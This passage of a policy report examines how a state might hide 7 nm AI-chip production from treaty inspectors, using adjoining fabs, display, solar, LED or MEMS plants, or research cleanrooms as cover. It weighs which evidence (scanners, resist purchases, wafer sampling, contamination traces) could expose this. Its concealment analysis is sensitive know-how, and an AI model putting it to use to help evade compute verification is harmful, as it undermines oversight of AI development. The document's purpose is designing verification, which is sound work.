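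The article describes similar neighbours elsewhere. Pengjin High-Tech, a start-up that works with the semiconductor gallium nitride, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, an advanced chipmaker in Huawei's network. The United States had blacklisted PXW but not Pengjin. Pensun, also not blacklisted, had a new fab next to a SMIC site in Shenzhen. Patel and colleagues add that a company could have tools delivered to a warehouse and later install them in any fab.

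The satellite images show that the buildings are close together, and the incomplete chart of how the companies are related suggests why their owners might cooperate. Neither shows a tool or a wafer moving between the buildings for a forbidden purpose.

Members of Congress repeated the story without adding to the evidence. McCaul (2024), in *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement*, says the restricted side of the bridge is SMIC South, the company's most advanced line, but cites SemiAnalysis for the bridge. McCaul, who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called SMIC South's progress at 7 nm "a smoking gun" for violations of export law. That goes too far, because SMIC could have stockpiled tools under valid licences, as the letter itself suggests, or bought them from Dutch and Japanese companies that faced looser rules.

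McCaul asked the Commerce Department to check every SMIC fab, and to pause the company's existing licences if China refused an audit. The department acknowledged the letter and said it would reply through official channels, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Congressman accuses SMIC of making 7nm chips for China*. Alan Estevez, who ran the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had already said at a hearing that SMIC had "potentially" broken US rules by making a 7 nm phone chip for Huawei. He would not discuss any investigation, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker SMIC 'potentially' broke US law*, and his answer did not concern the bridge.

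BIS changed its rules a month after McCaul's letter. Under the new rules (Federal Register, 2024), if a bridge or tunnel connects an ordinary fab to one that makes advanced chips, equipment sellers must treat the two as a single facility, unless BIS has issued an opinion confirming that the ordinary fab's own process is not advanced. The rules also now treat it as a warning sign when a mature-node fab orders tools that only advanced production needs. The wording suggests that officials took the bridge problem seriously, but it does not confirm what happened at SMIC.

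John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), complained that the rule had created a new loophole for connected fabs. He did not identify the clause in his letter, and the printed text is stricter than he implied, so he may have meant the exception. A clearer gap is that the rule requires a physical connection, and Pengjin and PXW had a street between them.

In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one, but two months later it suspended the change for a year. The House Select Committee on the CCP had pointed out that Chinese firms do not need formal ownership links to cooperate. It found that one investment company owned by the city of Shenzhen controlled PXW, two other fabs and an equipment maker. The newest US rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, focuses on remote access to AI chips and on the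 checks chipmakers must run on their customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Patel and colleagues conclude that the United States should treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable, because it cannot control what happens to a tool after delivery. That is reasonable for export controls, which give American officials little access. According to a bipartisan congressional letter quoted by the House Select Committee, visits need Chinese permission, can take weeks or months to arrange, and happen under escort. An agreement could give inspectors much better access. Given SMIC's example, they should inspect the buildings at both ends of any bridge, and probably the building across the street.

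### What product teardowns can reveal

Outsiders discovered SMIC's 7 nm process because they could buy a product containing a chip made with it. In July 2022, the Canadian company TechInsights reported on the processor from a Bitcoin-mining machine sold by MinerVa. SMIC had not announced a 7 nm product, but the processor had been on the market for about a year. Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone drew far more attention when it went on sale in August 2023, and TechInsights identified its SMIC-made 7 nm processor within days.

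To examine a chip, analysts dissolve the package, remove the circuit layer by layer, and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. They also cut through the die to see the transistors from the side. Gates 57 nm apart leave little doubt about the chip's generation, since gates in a 28 nm process are roughly 117 nm apart. Fin shapes, materials and the layout of standard circuits can point to a particular manufacturer.

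This method can expose a false account of who made a chip. In October 2024, researchers found that TSMC had produced a die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. The House Select Committee on the CCP says a Chinese firm, Sophgo, had ordered nearly three million of these dies as if for its own products. The researchers were right, but by then TSMC had made enough dies to fill several very large data centres.

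Chips in a secret data centre would not be on sale. Someone using the computers over a network could measure their speed but could not see the size of the transistors. To get a chip, analysts would have to wait for an insider to bring one out, for a broken one to turn up in scrap, or for the state to sell its old hardware. Even then, a teardown might not reveal which fab was cheating if the same company openly ran a similar process elsewhere.

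A chip register would make a single leaked chip more useful. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that an international body record all powerful AI chips and monitor all relevant fabs. If every legal chip had a registered number, an unregistered one made after the agreement began would be evidence of a violation wherever it was found, though someone would still have to obtain it.

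### What inspectors could find inside

States have rarely tried to cheat at nuclear sites under regular inspection. Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert enough material for a weapon from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia both planned to. This suggests that inspections deter cheating at the sites inspected. But nobody has tested this kind of inspection in a fab, and Baker notes that AI has no obvious equivalent of the telltale particles that enrichment plants release.

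*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to estimate the most chips it could be making. This would work well for a fab with no scanners suitable for advanced chips. In the 40,000-wafer example, however, five immersion scanners could make 500,000 exposures a month, enough for 12,500 wafers at 7 nm, which is more than the output of twelve small reference fabs. By counting the scanners, inspectors would learn that the fab could make advanced chips secretly, but not whether it was doing so.

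A full inventory of the other machines would be more informative. Inspectors could ask why a 28 nm fab had so many atomic-layer deposition chambers, or epitaxy machines suited to fins. They could also compare serial numbers with the manufacturers' sales records to look for missing tools. But a scanner keeps its serial number when engineers upgrade it, so inspectors would need to measure its performance or seal the parts that affect it.

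Sales records will also become less useful if China makes its own scanners. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reports that a state-backed Shanghai company has begun mass-producing immersion machines, and that the first are due at SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT that year. But James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, puts the first viable Chinese scanner for 7 nm work as late as 2038. A verifier should not rely on the later date, and could ask for monitoring at the scanner factory as well as at the fabs.

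Masks are harder to use as evidence. A fab of this size might store more than ten thousand of them for hundreds of products, while one secret processor would need only about 80. The secret masks also wouldn't have noticeably finer patterns, because each one carries only part of a layer, with lines about as far apart as on a 28 nm mask. To identify them, an inspector would have to notice that many masks belonged to the same product, or overlay several patterns.

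Counting wafers has a similar problem. The number of blank wafers entering a fab should equal the number of wafers leaving, plus scrap and work in progress. But fabs also use test wafers to check their machines, often more than a tenth of the number they process for customers, and the 1,000 secret starts would be only 2.5% of the normal total. Inspectors could reduce this uncertainty by scanning the serial number that manufacturers etch into each wafer and by watching scrap leave the building.

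Chemical purchases could confirm a suspicion. In the example, the fab would use 10 or 11% more immersion photoresist for each declared wafer, whether it sacrificed declared output or used a spare scanner. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for this resist, according to James, so inspectors under an agreement could check a Chinese fab's purchases against foreign companies' sales. Stockpiling would not defeat this check for long, because the resist expires within months. However, 28 nm products differ in how many immersion layers they need, so a change in the product mix could cause an equally large rise.

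Machine records would be the best of the indirect checks. A scanner records which mask it used on which wafer and when. A wafer that returned for its fortieth immersion exposure would be very hard to explain as a 28 nm product. The fab could falsify its logs, but the totals would also have to match its resist purchases and the pulse count that the scanner's laser keeps to track wear on its parts. Instruments on the machines or their power supplies, an option Baker describes, could add a count independent of the fab's software.

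### Sampling the wafers in process

Inspectors could also take boxes of wafers off the line and examine the contents. Wasil and colleagues suggest inspecting chips partway through production, mainly to check for control features that an agreement might require. The same inspection would reveal the node, because a 7 nm wafer has fins after the first few rounds of processing and a 28 nm wafer normally has none. Large dies would be visible without a microscope, but inspectors would need one to tell a processor from a silicon interposer, which can be just as big and is a legitimate product of a mature-node fab.

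The slow pace of 7 nm production helps here. The number of wafers on a line equals the number started each day multiplied by the days each one stays. The declared work would keep about 64,000 wafers in process and the secret work 3,200, or about 5% of the total. If inspectors chose n boxes at random, and a share f of all boxes held secret wafers, their chance of picking at least one would be

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

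If 4.8% of the wafer boxes in the fab hold secret wafers, inspectors who check about 60 boxes at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. Each secret wafer would also spend more than three months on the production line, so even one surprise visit a quarter would find work in progress.

The formula assumes that inspectors can choose from every box in the building. Checking boxes from the main hall, however many, would not reveal secret wafers kept in a separate room, so inspectors must also compare the building with its drawings. They would also need to come at short notice, because 3,200 wafers, at 25 to a box, fill only 128 boxes, which a single lorry could take away. The extra machines, and any wafers already inside them, would be much harder to move.

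Insiders are another risk for the state. Wafers move in sealed boxes on automatic tracks, so many operators never see what they are processing, but the engineers who set up the etchers and scanners would know. Baker's outline of one possible inspection system includes broad authority to interview people. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face conversations, so that employees would not have to find their own way to make contact. Interviews would be more useful in a working commercial fab than in one hidden in a mountain, because more of the staff would have no part in the secret.

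### Trade secrets and the limits of access

A fab would have good commercial reasons to resist many of these checks. Its masks contain its customers' circuits, inspectors could work out its yields and sales from its logs, and its machine settings are among its most valuable secrets. Close-up images of unfinished wafers could help a competitor copy the process. A cheating state could make the same objections, and inspectors would have trouble telling whether they were sincere.

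Wasil and colleagues propose limited access, in which inspectors learn only what they need to judge compliance. In a fab, they could count a wafer's exposures without seeing the machine settings. Using an idea from research on nuclear warhead inspections, they could examine samples with a sealed microscope that shows only whether the gates are closer together than an agreed limit. Both sides would have to trust the instrument, and nobody seems to have built one for this purpose.

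*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends neutral verification bodies and ways of sharing data that protect companies' privacy. The paper mainly addresses sabotaged or altered chips, but its conclusion that no single technique is enough also applies to hidden production. A neutral body could compare resist sales, laser pulses and wafer counts, then tell the treaty's members only whether the totals agree.

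Digital signatures could protect the records from later changes. *Silicon Provenance Building Trust Through Traceability Authenticity and Lifecycle Auditability*, from the chip industry's trade association, SEMI, describes a record that traces each device from raw wafer to finished product. The fab could give inspectors a hash of each entry (a short code that changes if anyone alters the data) and later reveal only the entries they chose to check. This would expose altered records, but inspectors would still have to find any unrecorded wafers on the line.

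All these checks depend on the agreement covering mature-node fabs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests inspecting fabs to confirm that they stay under a production limit or make only authorised designs, but does not specify which nodes. Baker's most detailed list of measures is for "cutting-edge fabs", which would leave out the 28 nm plant in the example. A better rule would include any fab with an immersion scanner, whatever its operator declares it makes. That would add many ordinary factories to the inspectors' workload, but would leave out older plants that could not make 7 nm chips without new scanners.

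## Display, LED, solar and MEMS plants as cover

If inspectors visit every chip fab that has an immersion scanner, a state might prefer to cheat in a clean factory that does not officially make chips. The display, LED, solar and MEMS industries all have such factories. MEMS, or micro-electromechanical systems, are tiny mechanical devices on silicon wafers, such as the motion sensors and microphones in phones.

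Display, LED, solar and MEMS plants all use some of the same gases and acids as a chip fab, so tanker deliveries would not look unusual. None of these plants could make 7 nm chips with its existing machines.

### How the plants compare with the small reference fab

The figures below are rough estimates for commercial plants, and many real plants fall outside them. The solar column describes a plant that makes cells from silicon wafers it buys.

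| | Small reference fab | Display | LED | Solar | MEMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanroom | 4,000 m² | 50,000–150,000 m² | 2,000–20,000 m² | 20,000–100,000 m² | 1,000–10,000 m² |
| ISO air class (lower is cleaner) | 5, and cleaner inside the machines | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8, or no formal class | 4–6 |
| Floor vibration limit | VC-D to VC-E | VC-C | VC-A to VC-B | none | VC-B to VC-C |
| Ceiling height | 4–5 m | 5–8 m | 3–4 m | 4–8 m | 3–4 m |
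| Average power | 10 MW | 50–150 MW | 5–30 MW | 20–50 MW | 2–15 MW |
| Main gases besides nitrogen | silane, fluorine compounds, hydrogen | silane, ammonia, fluorine compounds | ammonia, hydrogen, gallium compounds | silane, ammonia, boron or phosphorus compounds | fluorine compounds, silane |
| Wafer or panel | 300 mm silicon | glass, up to 2.9 × 3.4 m | 100–150 mm, often sapphire | silicon squares, 182–210 mm | 150–200 mm silicon |
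| Width of finest lines | under 10 nm | 1.5–3 µm | 1–5 µm | 20–40 µm | 0.5–5 µm |

A display plant builds millions of simple transistors on each sheet of glass, using the same cycle of deposition, lithography and etching as a chip fab. The small reference fab would fill 3 to 8% of the plant's cleanroom and add 7 to 20% to its power use. Even the large reference fab would fit. Plants that make phone screens are the most similar to chip fabs, because many also use ion implanters and powerful ultraviolet lasers.

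But the state would still have to bring in all 150 tools, since machines built for sheets of glass cannot process wafers. It would also have to wall off part of the cleanroom, add particle and chemical filters, control the temperature more tightly and purify the water further.

The floor would need work too. Daeil Systems' *Generic Vibration Criteria* recommends VC-C for the scanners in display plants, which allows two to four times the vibration velocity permitted for a chip scanner's floor. *A study on AGV‐induced floor micro‐vibration in TFT‐LCD high‐technology fabs* (Lee, Wang and Su, 2012) examines one source of this vibration, the automated vehicles that carry glass around the plant. A display plant is still a better start than an ordinary factory because, as Brownjohn notes in *Vibration control of sensitive manufacturing facilities*, vibration limits begin to govern the structure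 of buildings for both chips and displays. Isolation platforms or a separate slab under four scanners would probably be enough to meet the chip scanners' stricter limit.

LED plants grow thin crystals of gallium nitride or similar compounds on small wafers. The reactors that do this are their most important machines, but a silicon fab has no use for them. The cleanrooms are often large enough for the small reference fab, but the air is dirtier and the ceilings are low for overhead wafer transport. A state would have to rebuild the floor and air system and replace almost every tool.

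A solar plant is closer to a heavy industrial site. One that makes 5 GW of cells a year produces about 1.7 million cells a day. It screen-prints their metal lines instead of using lithography. The plant has plenty of space and electricity and uses a lot of hydrofluoric acid, but it usually lacks a subfab and very clean air, and its floor is ordinary concrete. Making 7 nm chips there would mean building a new fab inside the hall, although neighbours would see only a solar factory.

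MEMS plants have the most relevant equipment, because they etch, coat and heat silicon wafers. They also employ engineers who understand these steps. But their machines handle smaller wafers, and their lithography is far too coarse. CSEM's *MEMS foundry services* describes a typical small Swiss operation that processes 150 mm wafers in small to medium volumes. Only a large MEMS plant would have 4,000 m² to spare.

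### Metals that ruin transistors

Sharing a building with a cover factory creates a contamination problem that a cavern does not, because some cover products contain layers of the same metals that advanced fabs try to keep off their wafers. These fabs commonly try to keep stray metals below about 10 billion atoms per square centimetre of wafer, or roughly one for every 70,000 silicon atoms on the surface.

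Gold, which LED and MEMS makers use for electrical contacts, spreads quickly through hot silicon and lets current leak through transistors that should be off. Copper does similar damage and moves even faster. At 900 °C it can pass through the full thickness of a wafer in a few minutes, so a trace amount on the back can reach the transistors on the front.

Unplanned traces of gallium or arsenic from gallium arsenide, the base of many red LEDs, can change how a silicon transistor behaves. Chipmakers control how silicon conducts by adding tiny amounts of other elements. Arsenic makes it conduct with electrons, and gallium has the opposite effect.

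Sodium is the classic contaminant. Its ions drift through the insulator under a transistor's gate and change the voltage at which the transistor switches. If they all collect next to the silicon, the change is

V = qNt/ε

where q is the charge of one ion, N is the number of ions per unit of area, t is the thickness of the insulator, and ε describes how the insulator responds to an electric field. With 100 billion ions per square centimetre, a silicon dioxide layer 100 nm thick, as in early chips, gives a change of almost half a volt. In a 7 nm-class transistor, the insulator behaves like a layer about 1 nm thick, so the same contamination changes the voltage by less than 5 millivolts. Sodium still matters for the thicker insulators elsewhere on the chip, but it is much less of a threat than it used to be.

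Display glass is also less of a sodium risk than it might seem, because display makers buy glass with almost no sodium to protect their own transistors. Sodium contamination is more likely in MEMS plants. They often seal devices by bonding silicon to a glass that contains sodium, a method that relies on sodium ions moving through the glass.

These contaminants travel mainly on things that touch wafers, such as robot arms, carrying boxes, gloves and chemical baths, so a secret line would need its own set. Chipmakers already know how to keep equipment separate, because 7 nm chips have copper wiring. They add the copper after building the transistors, and they reserve certain machines and boxes for wafers that carry it.

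Air and water systems would require more construction. LED plants use ammonia by the tonne, and even traces of it damage DUV photoresist. The secret line would need its own air circulation, with a fresh-air intake well away from the plant's exhaust. It could use partly purified water from the plant's main supply, but it would need its own final purification stage and would have to avoid water recycled from the other products. Staff would need a separate changing room and route because they could carry metal in on their clothes.

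The state loses little from this separation in a display, LED or solar plant, because the cover line's machines wouldn't be useful for 7 nm chips anyway. It loses more in a MEMS plant, where the etchers and furnaces are the main attraction. CSEM advertises that it is open to a wide range of materials, which helps customers with unusual designs but makes the same machines a poor choice for advanced transistors.

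Contamination control would also give the operator a plausible reason to keep most employees, and perhaps inspectors, out of a locked room. An agreement should therefore give inspectors the right to enter every cleanroom after putting on cleanroom clothing.

Inspectors might be able to use contamination as evidence. The gate insulator in a 7 nm-class chip contains hafnium, and the transistors usually contain germanium. Neither has an obvious use in an ordinary solar or display plant, so finding both in exhaust ducts or waste water would be suspicious. This might partly make up for the lack of telltale particles, which Baker noted. But someone would first have to show that a fab's filters and waste treatment leave enough hafnium and germanium to measure.

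### What buyers have done with old display plants

Companies have converted several display plants in recent years, mostly in Taiwan, where panel makers are closing older lines. The prices below use approximate exchange rates.

| Former display site | Buyer and date of deal | Price | New use | From deal to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUO L3B, Hsinchu | Vanguard, April 2021 | $32.5 million | mature chips on 200 mm wafers | 8 months to handover |
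| Innolux, Tainan | TSMC, August 2024 | $531 million | packaging | about 16 months expected |
| AUO, Tainan | Micron, August 2024 | part of a $254 million deal | wafer testing | unknown |
| Sharp Sakai, larger part | SoftBank, early 2025 | $677 million | data centre | 2026 expected |
| Sharp Sakai, smaller part | KDDI, April 2025 | $68 million | data centre | under 10 months |
| AUO, Kaohsiung | ASE, July 2026 | $194 million | probably packaging | unknown |
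| AUO, Taichung | TSMC, October 2026 | $1.2 billion | unannounced, probably packaging | lines close during 2027 |
| AUO, Huaya | SPIL, November 2026 | about $610 million | probably packaging | unknown |

TSMC's purchase of the Innolux plant is the best example of how such a conversion works. The company needed more packaging capacity, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. The building has a floor area of about 317,000 m², according to Focus Taiwan. TSMC planned to remove the LCD equipment and install packaging lines, according to Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Invests 850 Billion KRW to Acquire Innolux Factory Under Foxconn*. TrendForce's *TSMC’s Newly Acquired AP8 Facility in Southern Taiwan Rumored to Start Production* (2024) cited a forecast that the plant would open in the second half of 2025.

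TSMC bought display plants mainly to save time. Sean (2026), in *TSMC pays NT$38.8B for AUO's Taichung display plant*, explains that a display plant already has land, permits, power and water, and that the Innolux purchase let TSMC skip a slow environmental review. A cheating state could presumably exempt itself from that review, so it would save less time by converting a display plant. The cleanroom still needs rebuilding, because chip and packaging lines require much cleaner air than display lines, as well as different chemicals, water and vibration control.

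Micron bought two AUO plants for NT$8.1 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *AUO to sell 2 plants to Micron Taiwan for NT$8.1 billion* (2024). The Taipei Times (2024) reported that Micron planned to use the Tainan plant to test memory wafers made elsewhere. AUO also agreed to sell its solar subsidiary's Taichung facilities, the only solar property among these deals, for NT$700 million.

The 2026 sales follow the same pattern. *Panel makers turn old fabs into AI-advanced packaging hubs* (Kuo, 2026) reports that Taiwanese panel makers are selling old plants to chipmakers and packaging firms, or keeping them to develop their own packaging. The packaging firm ASE bought AUO's Kaohsiung plant, according to *AUO sells two plants in two days* (Kuo, 2026). ASE's sister company SPIL bought AUO's Huaya plant after a sale to the computer maker Quanta collapsed, according to *友達華亞廠閃電換手新買家 197億元賣給矽品、處分利益104億元*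 (DIGITIMES, 2026).

TSMC has said only that it will use AUO's Taichung site for operations and production. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Two AUO Fabs Worth TWD 30B+* (2026) earlier relayed a report that TSMC wanted the plants for packaging on large panels. The conversion cannot start until AUO has moved its production and customers have approved the new lines. Employees expect the two plants to stop in April and September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *AUO's Handover Date for Two Plants Sold to TSMC Remains Unset* (2026).

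Sharp's large television-panel works at Sakai, near Osaka, became a site for data centres. SoftBank (2024) planned to reuse its land, buildings, power supply and cooling for a data centre of more than 150 MW, which was expected to open in 2026, according to Reuters' *SoftBank, OpenAI to build AI data centre in Japan, Nikkei reports*. The telecoms company KDDI moved faster. It opened a 48 MW data centre with 57,000 m² of floor space less than ten months after buying its part of the site, according to Caillavet's *Japan’s KDDI Launches Service at 48MW Osaka AI Data Centre* (2026). Jiji Press' *KDDI’s AI Data Center in Osaka Begins Operations* (2026) attributes the speed to the existing power and cooling equipment.

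Only AUO's L3B became a front-end fab. Vanguard, a Taiwanese maker of mature chips, took over the building on 1 January 2022 (SemiMedia, *VIS completes the acquisition of AUO's L3B fab*, 2022). It had expected to process about 40,000 wafers a month there (SemiMedia, *VIS acquires AUO's fab to expand production capacity of 200mm*, 2021). But CNA's *Taiwanese chipmaker Vanguard to acquire Hsinchu factory for NT$905 million* (2021) calls the site an existing "8-inch semiconductor fab", so it may have needed much less conversion than a normal display plant. TrendForce reported that Vanguard later said the building had room for more production but 200 mm equipment was hard to get. A hidden fab would probably have the same problem, with even fewer machines available to it.

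None of these plants became an advanced front-end fab. When Micron wanted another site for front-end memory production, it agreed to buy a fab from Powerchip, another Taiwanese chipmaker, for $1.8 billion. Even at a chip fab, Micron did not expect meaningful output until the second half of 2027, more than a year after the sale was due to close, according to Bloomberg's *Micron to Buy Taiwan Chip Fabrication Site for $1.8 Billion* (2026).

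This record does not rule out a 7 nm line in a display plant. Companies such as TSMC want tens of thousands of wafers a month at the best possible yield, and a building costs little compared with the machines inside. By Sean's figures, TSMC paid about NT$54,000 per square metre for the Innolux plant and NT$90,400 for the AUO one. At those prices, the small reference fab's 15,000 m² would cost $25 million to $42 million, less than one new immersion scanner. A commercial chipmaker has little reason to accept an awkward building to save so little, but a state that wanted secrecy might. The conversions don't show how long converting one to a 7 nm line would take or what yield it would reach, and the 16 months expected at Innolux were for packaging, which is easier.

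### Keeping the cover business believable

A working plant has to ship products that match its purchases. This is easiest for a display plant, because the secret line would need little compared with the plant itself. The small reference fab uses 10 to 20 tonnes of liquid chemicals a week, while a big display plant probably uses hundreds. A month of weak television sales could change the plant's power use by more than the 10 MW the secret line draws.

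The same 10 MW would double the consumption of a large MEMS plant or a mid-sized LED plant. An inspector could check for this by comparing the plant's electricity use per device sold with that of similar plants. A solar plant falls in between, and its cells are so standardised that inspectors could estimate normal electricity and acid use per cell quite accurately.

Some deliveries would be suspicious in any quantity:

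| | Display | LED | Solar | MEMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | no normal use | no normal use | no normal use | no normal use |
| 300 mm wafers | only for microdisplays | rare | no normal use | rare |
| Photoresist | large amounts, for coarse patterns | some, for coarse patterns | little or none | some, for coarse patterns |
| Polishing slurries | little | common, for sapphire | little or none | sometimes |

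An immersion scanner is the clearest sign of a hidden chip fab, because the patterns in all four industries are far too coarse to need one. Inspectors would have to check the model as well as the maker, because Nikon sells both scanners for display glass and immersion scanners for chips, and a crate from Nikon would look normal at a display plant. LED and MEMS makers often buy second-hand lithography machines from chip fabs, but these are older and simpler types.

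Display plants buy tonnes of photoresist, but it is made for longer wavelengths of light than the resist for immersion scanners, which is a different chemical product. None of the four kinds of plant should have any immersion resist. Slurries for polishing tungsten or copper would also be out of place in most of them, though an LED plant needs slurry to polish sapphire.

Wafers are less conclusive evidence because makers of microdisplays, the tiny screens in virtual-reality headsets, also use them. They put light-emitting layers on silicon wafers that already contain circuits, and some in China use 300 mm wafers. Fraunhofer IPMS, a German research institute, can process up to about 10,000 wafers of 200 mm a year in a 300 m² cleanroom. The small reference fab starts 12,000 larger wafers a year and needs more than ten times the space because it also has to make the transistors. A microdisplay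 maker with 4,000 m² of machines and a modest number of wafers would therefore have to explain why it needed so much equipment.

Someone checking less carefully could mistake solar silicon for chip silicon. The largest common solar cells are 210 mm squares, cut from crystals almost 300 mm across, which is close to the diameter of the largest chip wafers. But solar wafers arrive square, unpolished and less than a fifth as thick as chip wafers, so anyone who opened a box would see the difference.

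An idle plant avoids the problem of matching products to purchases, but it has no reason to draw a steady 10 MW or receive acid every week. A sale could explain the activity for a while. Neighbours expect builders, crates of machinery and new staff during a conversion, and the AUO sale shows that a plant can spend months waiting for its new owner. This would cover the installation of a secret fab, but production would have to continue for years after the conversion should have ended.

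A data centre is an unusual new use for a plant because it can draw tens of megawatts day and night without shipping anything. At KDDI's site, the small fab would use about a fifth of the 48 MW. However, a data centre does not need acids, large amounts of nitrogen or exhaust treatment, and the MIRI draft would put it under monitoring. Inspectors could count the chips and calculate how much power those chips should use.

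### Which plants would make the best cover

A display plant is the best of the four covers for front-end work. It has enough space, power and gas handling for either reference fab, and its normal operations are large enough to mask the smaller one. A declared mature-node fab is still a better choice because it already has most of the machines. A display plant becomes more attractive if an agreement provides for inspections only at chip fabs.

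A large MEMS plant comes second because it has silicon tools and engineers. It would be better suited to developing the difficult steps at small scale than to making 350,000 dies a year. Solar plants come third because they offer little more than an inconspicuous shell with good utilities. LED plants come last. Their cleanrooms are better than those of solar plants, but their ammonia, gold and gallium arsenide would raise the risk of contaminating transistors, and few have much power to spare.

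Display plants are more clearly the best cover for packaging, which needs no immersion scanners. A plant that openly packages other chips would also have an innocent reason to receive 300 mm wafers, copper chemicals and polishing slurries. MEMS plants are again second, because their staff already bond wafers together and make electrical connections through silicon. LED plants come third because they cut wafers and mount dies every day, but usually with less precision than HBM requires. Solar plants have almost no relevant equipment.

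Display plants are often converted to packaging, which gives a verifier more to check. The MIRI draft would follow AI chips through packaging, but it might not cover a former display plant that claimed to package only phone chips. Inspectors should at least visit any such plant that buys machines for attaching HBM.

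## University cleanrooms, research institutes and pilot lines as cover

A display plant could hide a secret fab's building and utilities, but an immersion scanner would look out of place there. Some research laboratories buy immersion scanners openly, and nobody expects them to ship a product. How much a state could gain from using such a laboratory as cover depends mostly on the laboratory's size.

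### Three sizes of research facility

A university cleanroom is a shared workshop. MIT.nano, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2018, is one of the best equipped. Researchers book time on its machines, which handle wafers of up to 200 mm, and often make only a few devices to test an idea. University cleanrooms rarely have an immersion scanner or a matched set of tools for a complete advanced process.

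Many do have an electron-beam writer, which draws directly on the resist and can make lines less than 10 nm wide. The trouble is its speed. The time it needs to expose one layer is

t = QA/I

where Q is the electric charge the resist needs per unit of area, A is the area the beam fills in, and I is the beam current. Suppose the resist needs 300 microcoulombs per square centimetre, the current is 10 nanoamperes, and the beam fills in 30% of an 8 cm² die. One layer then takes 20 hours. A die with thirty fine layers would take 25 days, so making 300,000 dies a year would require more than 20,000 writers, even if every die worked.

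A university could still make a militarily useful number of simpler chips. Twenty 200 mm wafers a month, each with about 1,170 dies of 25 mm², would give 140,000 working chips a year at a 50% yield. A missile or satellite programme might need only a few thousand. But these chips would be useless for training a large AI model.

National research institutes are much closer in size to the small reference fab. CEA-Leti in France has about 10,000 m² of cleanroom, slightly less than Imec. The Shanghai IC R&D Center also has a 300 mm line, but its capacity is harder to determine from outside.

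Albany NanoTech, in New York State, has 100,000 square feet (9,300 m²) of cleanroom space, immersion and EUV lithography, and tools for developing 7 to 5 nm processes, according to *Infrastructure and Capabilities*, a page by its operator, NY CREATES. The line runs day and night and can start more than 10,000 wafers a year on a full process, or more than 40,000 on short loops, which test only part of the process.

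Ten thousand wafers a year is about 830 a month, not far below the small reference fab's 1,000. With 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, they would provide about 97,000 H100-equivalents a year. However, the only established process that NY CREATES lists for customers' designs is at 65 nm, which needs less than half as many exposures as a 7 nm process without EUV. If the capacity figure assumes wafers of that kind, Albany might manage only 400 a month at 7 nm. With 0.2 flaws per square centimetre, a more realistic rate for a research line, those wafers would provide about 20,000 H100-equivalents a year.

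Rapidus is building a pilot line in Chitose, on the Japanese island of Hokkaido, that it intends to turn into a factory. It plans to start production at 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up*. In July 2025, DIGITIMES cited an estimate by the research company Omdia that Rapidus was already producing about 7,000 a month. The pilot line had started only three months earlier, so the figure was probably its capacity, not its output.

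The table compares these facilities with the small reference fab. Albany's tool count and Rapidus's cleanroom area are estimates that assume 25 m² per tool.

| | Small reference fab | Typical university cleanroom | Albany NanoTech | Rapidus, planned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanroom | 4,000 m² | a few hundred to 2,000 m² | 9,300 m² | at least 5,000 m² |
| Tools | 150 | 50–150, many of them manual | 300–400 | more than 200 |
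| Wafer size | 300 mm | up to 200 mm | 300 mm | 300 mm |
| Complete wafers per month | 1,000 | tens | 400–830 | 6,000 |
| H100-equivalents per year | 115,000 | practically none | 20,000–97,000 | at least 690,000 with good yields |

The Rapidus figure is based on its 2 nm dies being no better than 7 nm ones, so it would probably be far too low if the line worked well, but the line does not yet. Rapidus broke ground in September 2023 and made its first EUV exposure in April 2025 (James, 2026, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*). It had working test transistors by July 2025. In November 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company was having trouble combining them into SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor.

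Rapidus's president now expects production to begin between late 2027 and early 2028, according to DIGITIMES's *Rapidus社長明確表態 2奈米晶片最快2027年底量產* (2026). The company's high-end AI chips will take until fiscal 2028 or later, according to a Nikkei report cited in Faisal's *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (2026).

*Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*, a summary of Rapidus's plan by Japan's economy ministry (METI), puts research and development at about ¥2.6 trillion and mass-production investment at another ¥1.6 trillion, together more than $25 billion. Rapidus has also had a lot of help, including from toolmakers' engineers and IBM. A secret 7 nm line would attempt an older and easier process, but probably without toolmakers' engineers or a partner like IBM.

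### Advantages of a research cover

A research institute can explain almost any purchase. It might need an atomic-layer deposition chamber for one experiment, an unusual photoresist for another, and a scanner far better than its current products require. Foreign training is normal too. According to METI, Rapidus sent engineers to IBM's laboratory in Albany and joined a research programme at Imec.

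Research lines also normally have low output, which makes it harder to check their purchases against what they produce. A solar plant that buys silicon has to sell solar cells, but a research line can buy 10,000 wafers a year and have almost nothing to sell, because its staff cut up wafers to examine under a microscope, use them to test machines, or throw them away when an experiment ends. To account for the wafers, inspectors would have to monitor the scrap.

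Sampling wafers would be less useful at a research site than in a declared 28 nm fab. Finned transistors on a wafer would be strong evidence of cheating in the fab, but would prove nothing at a place like Albany, where developing them is part of the work.

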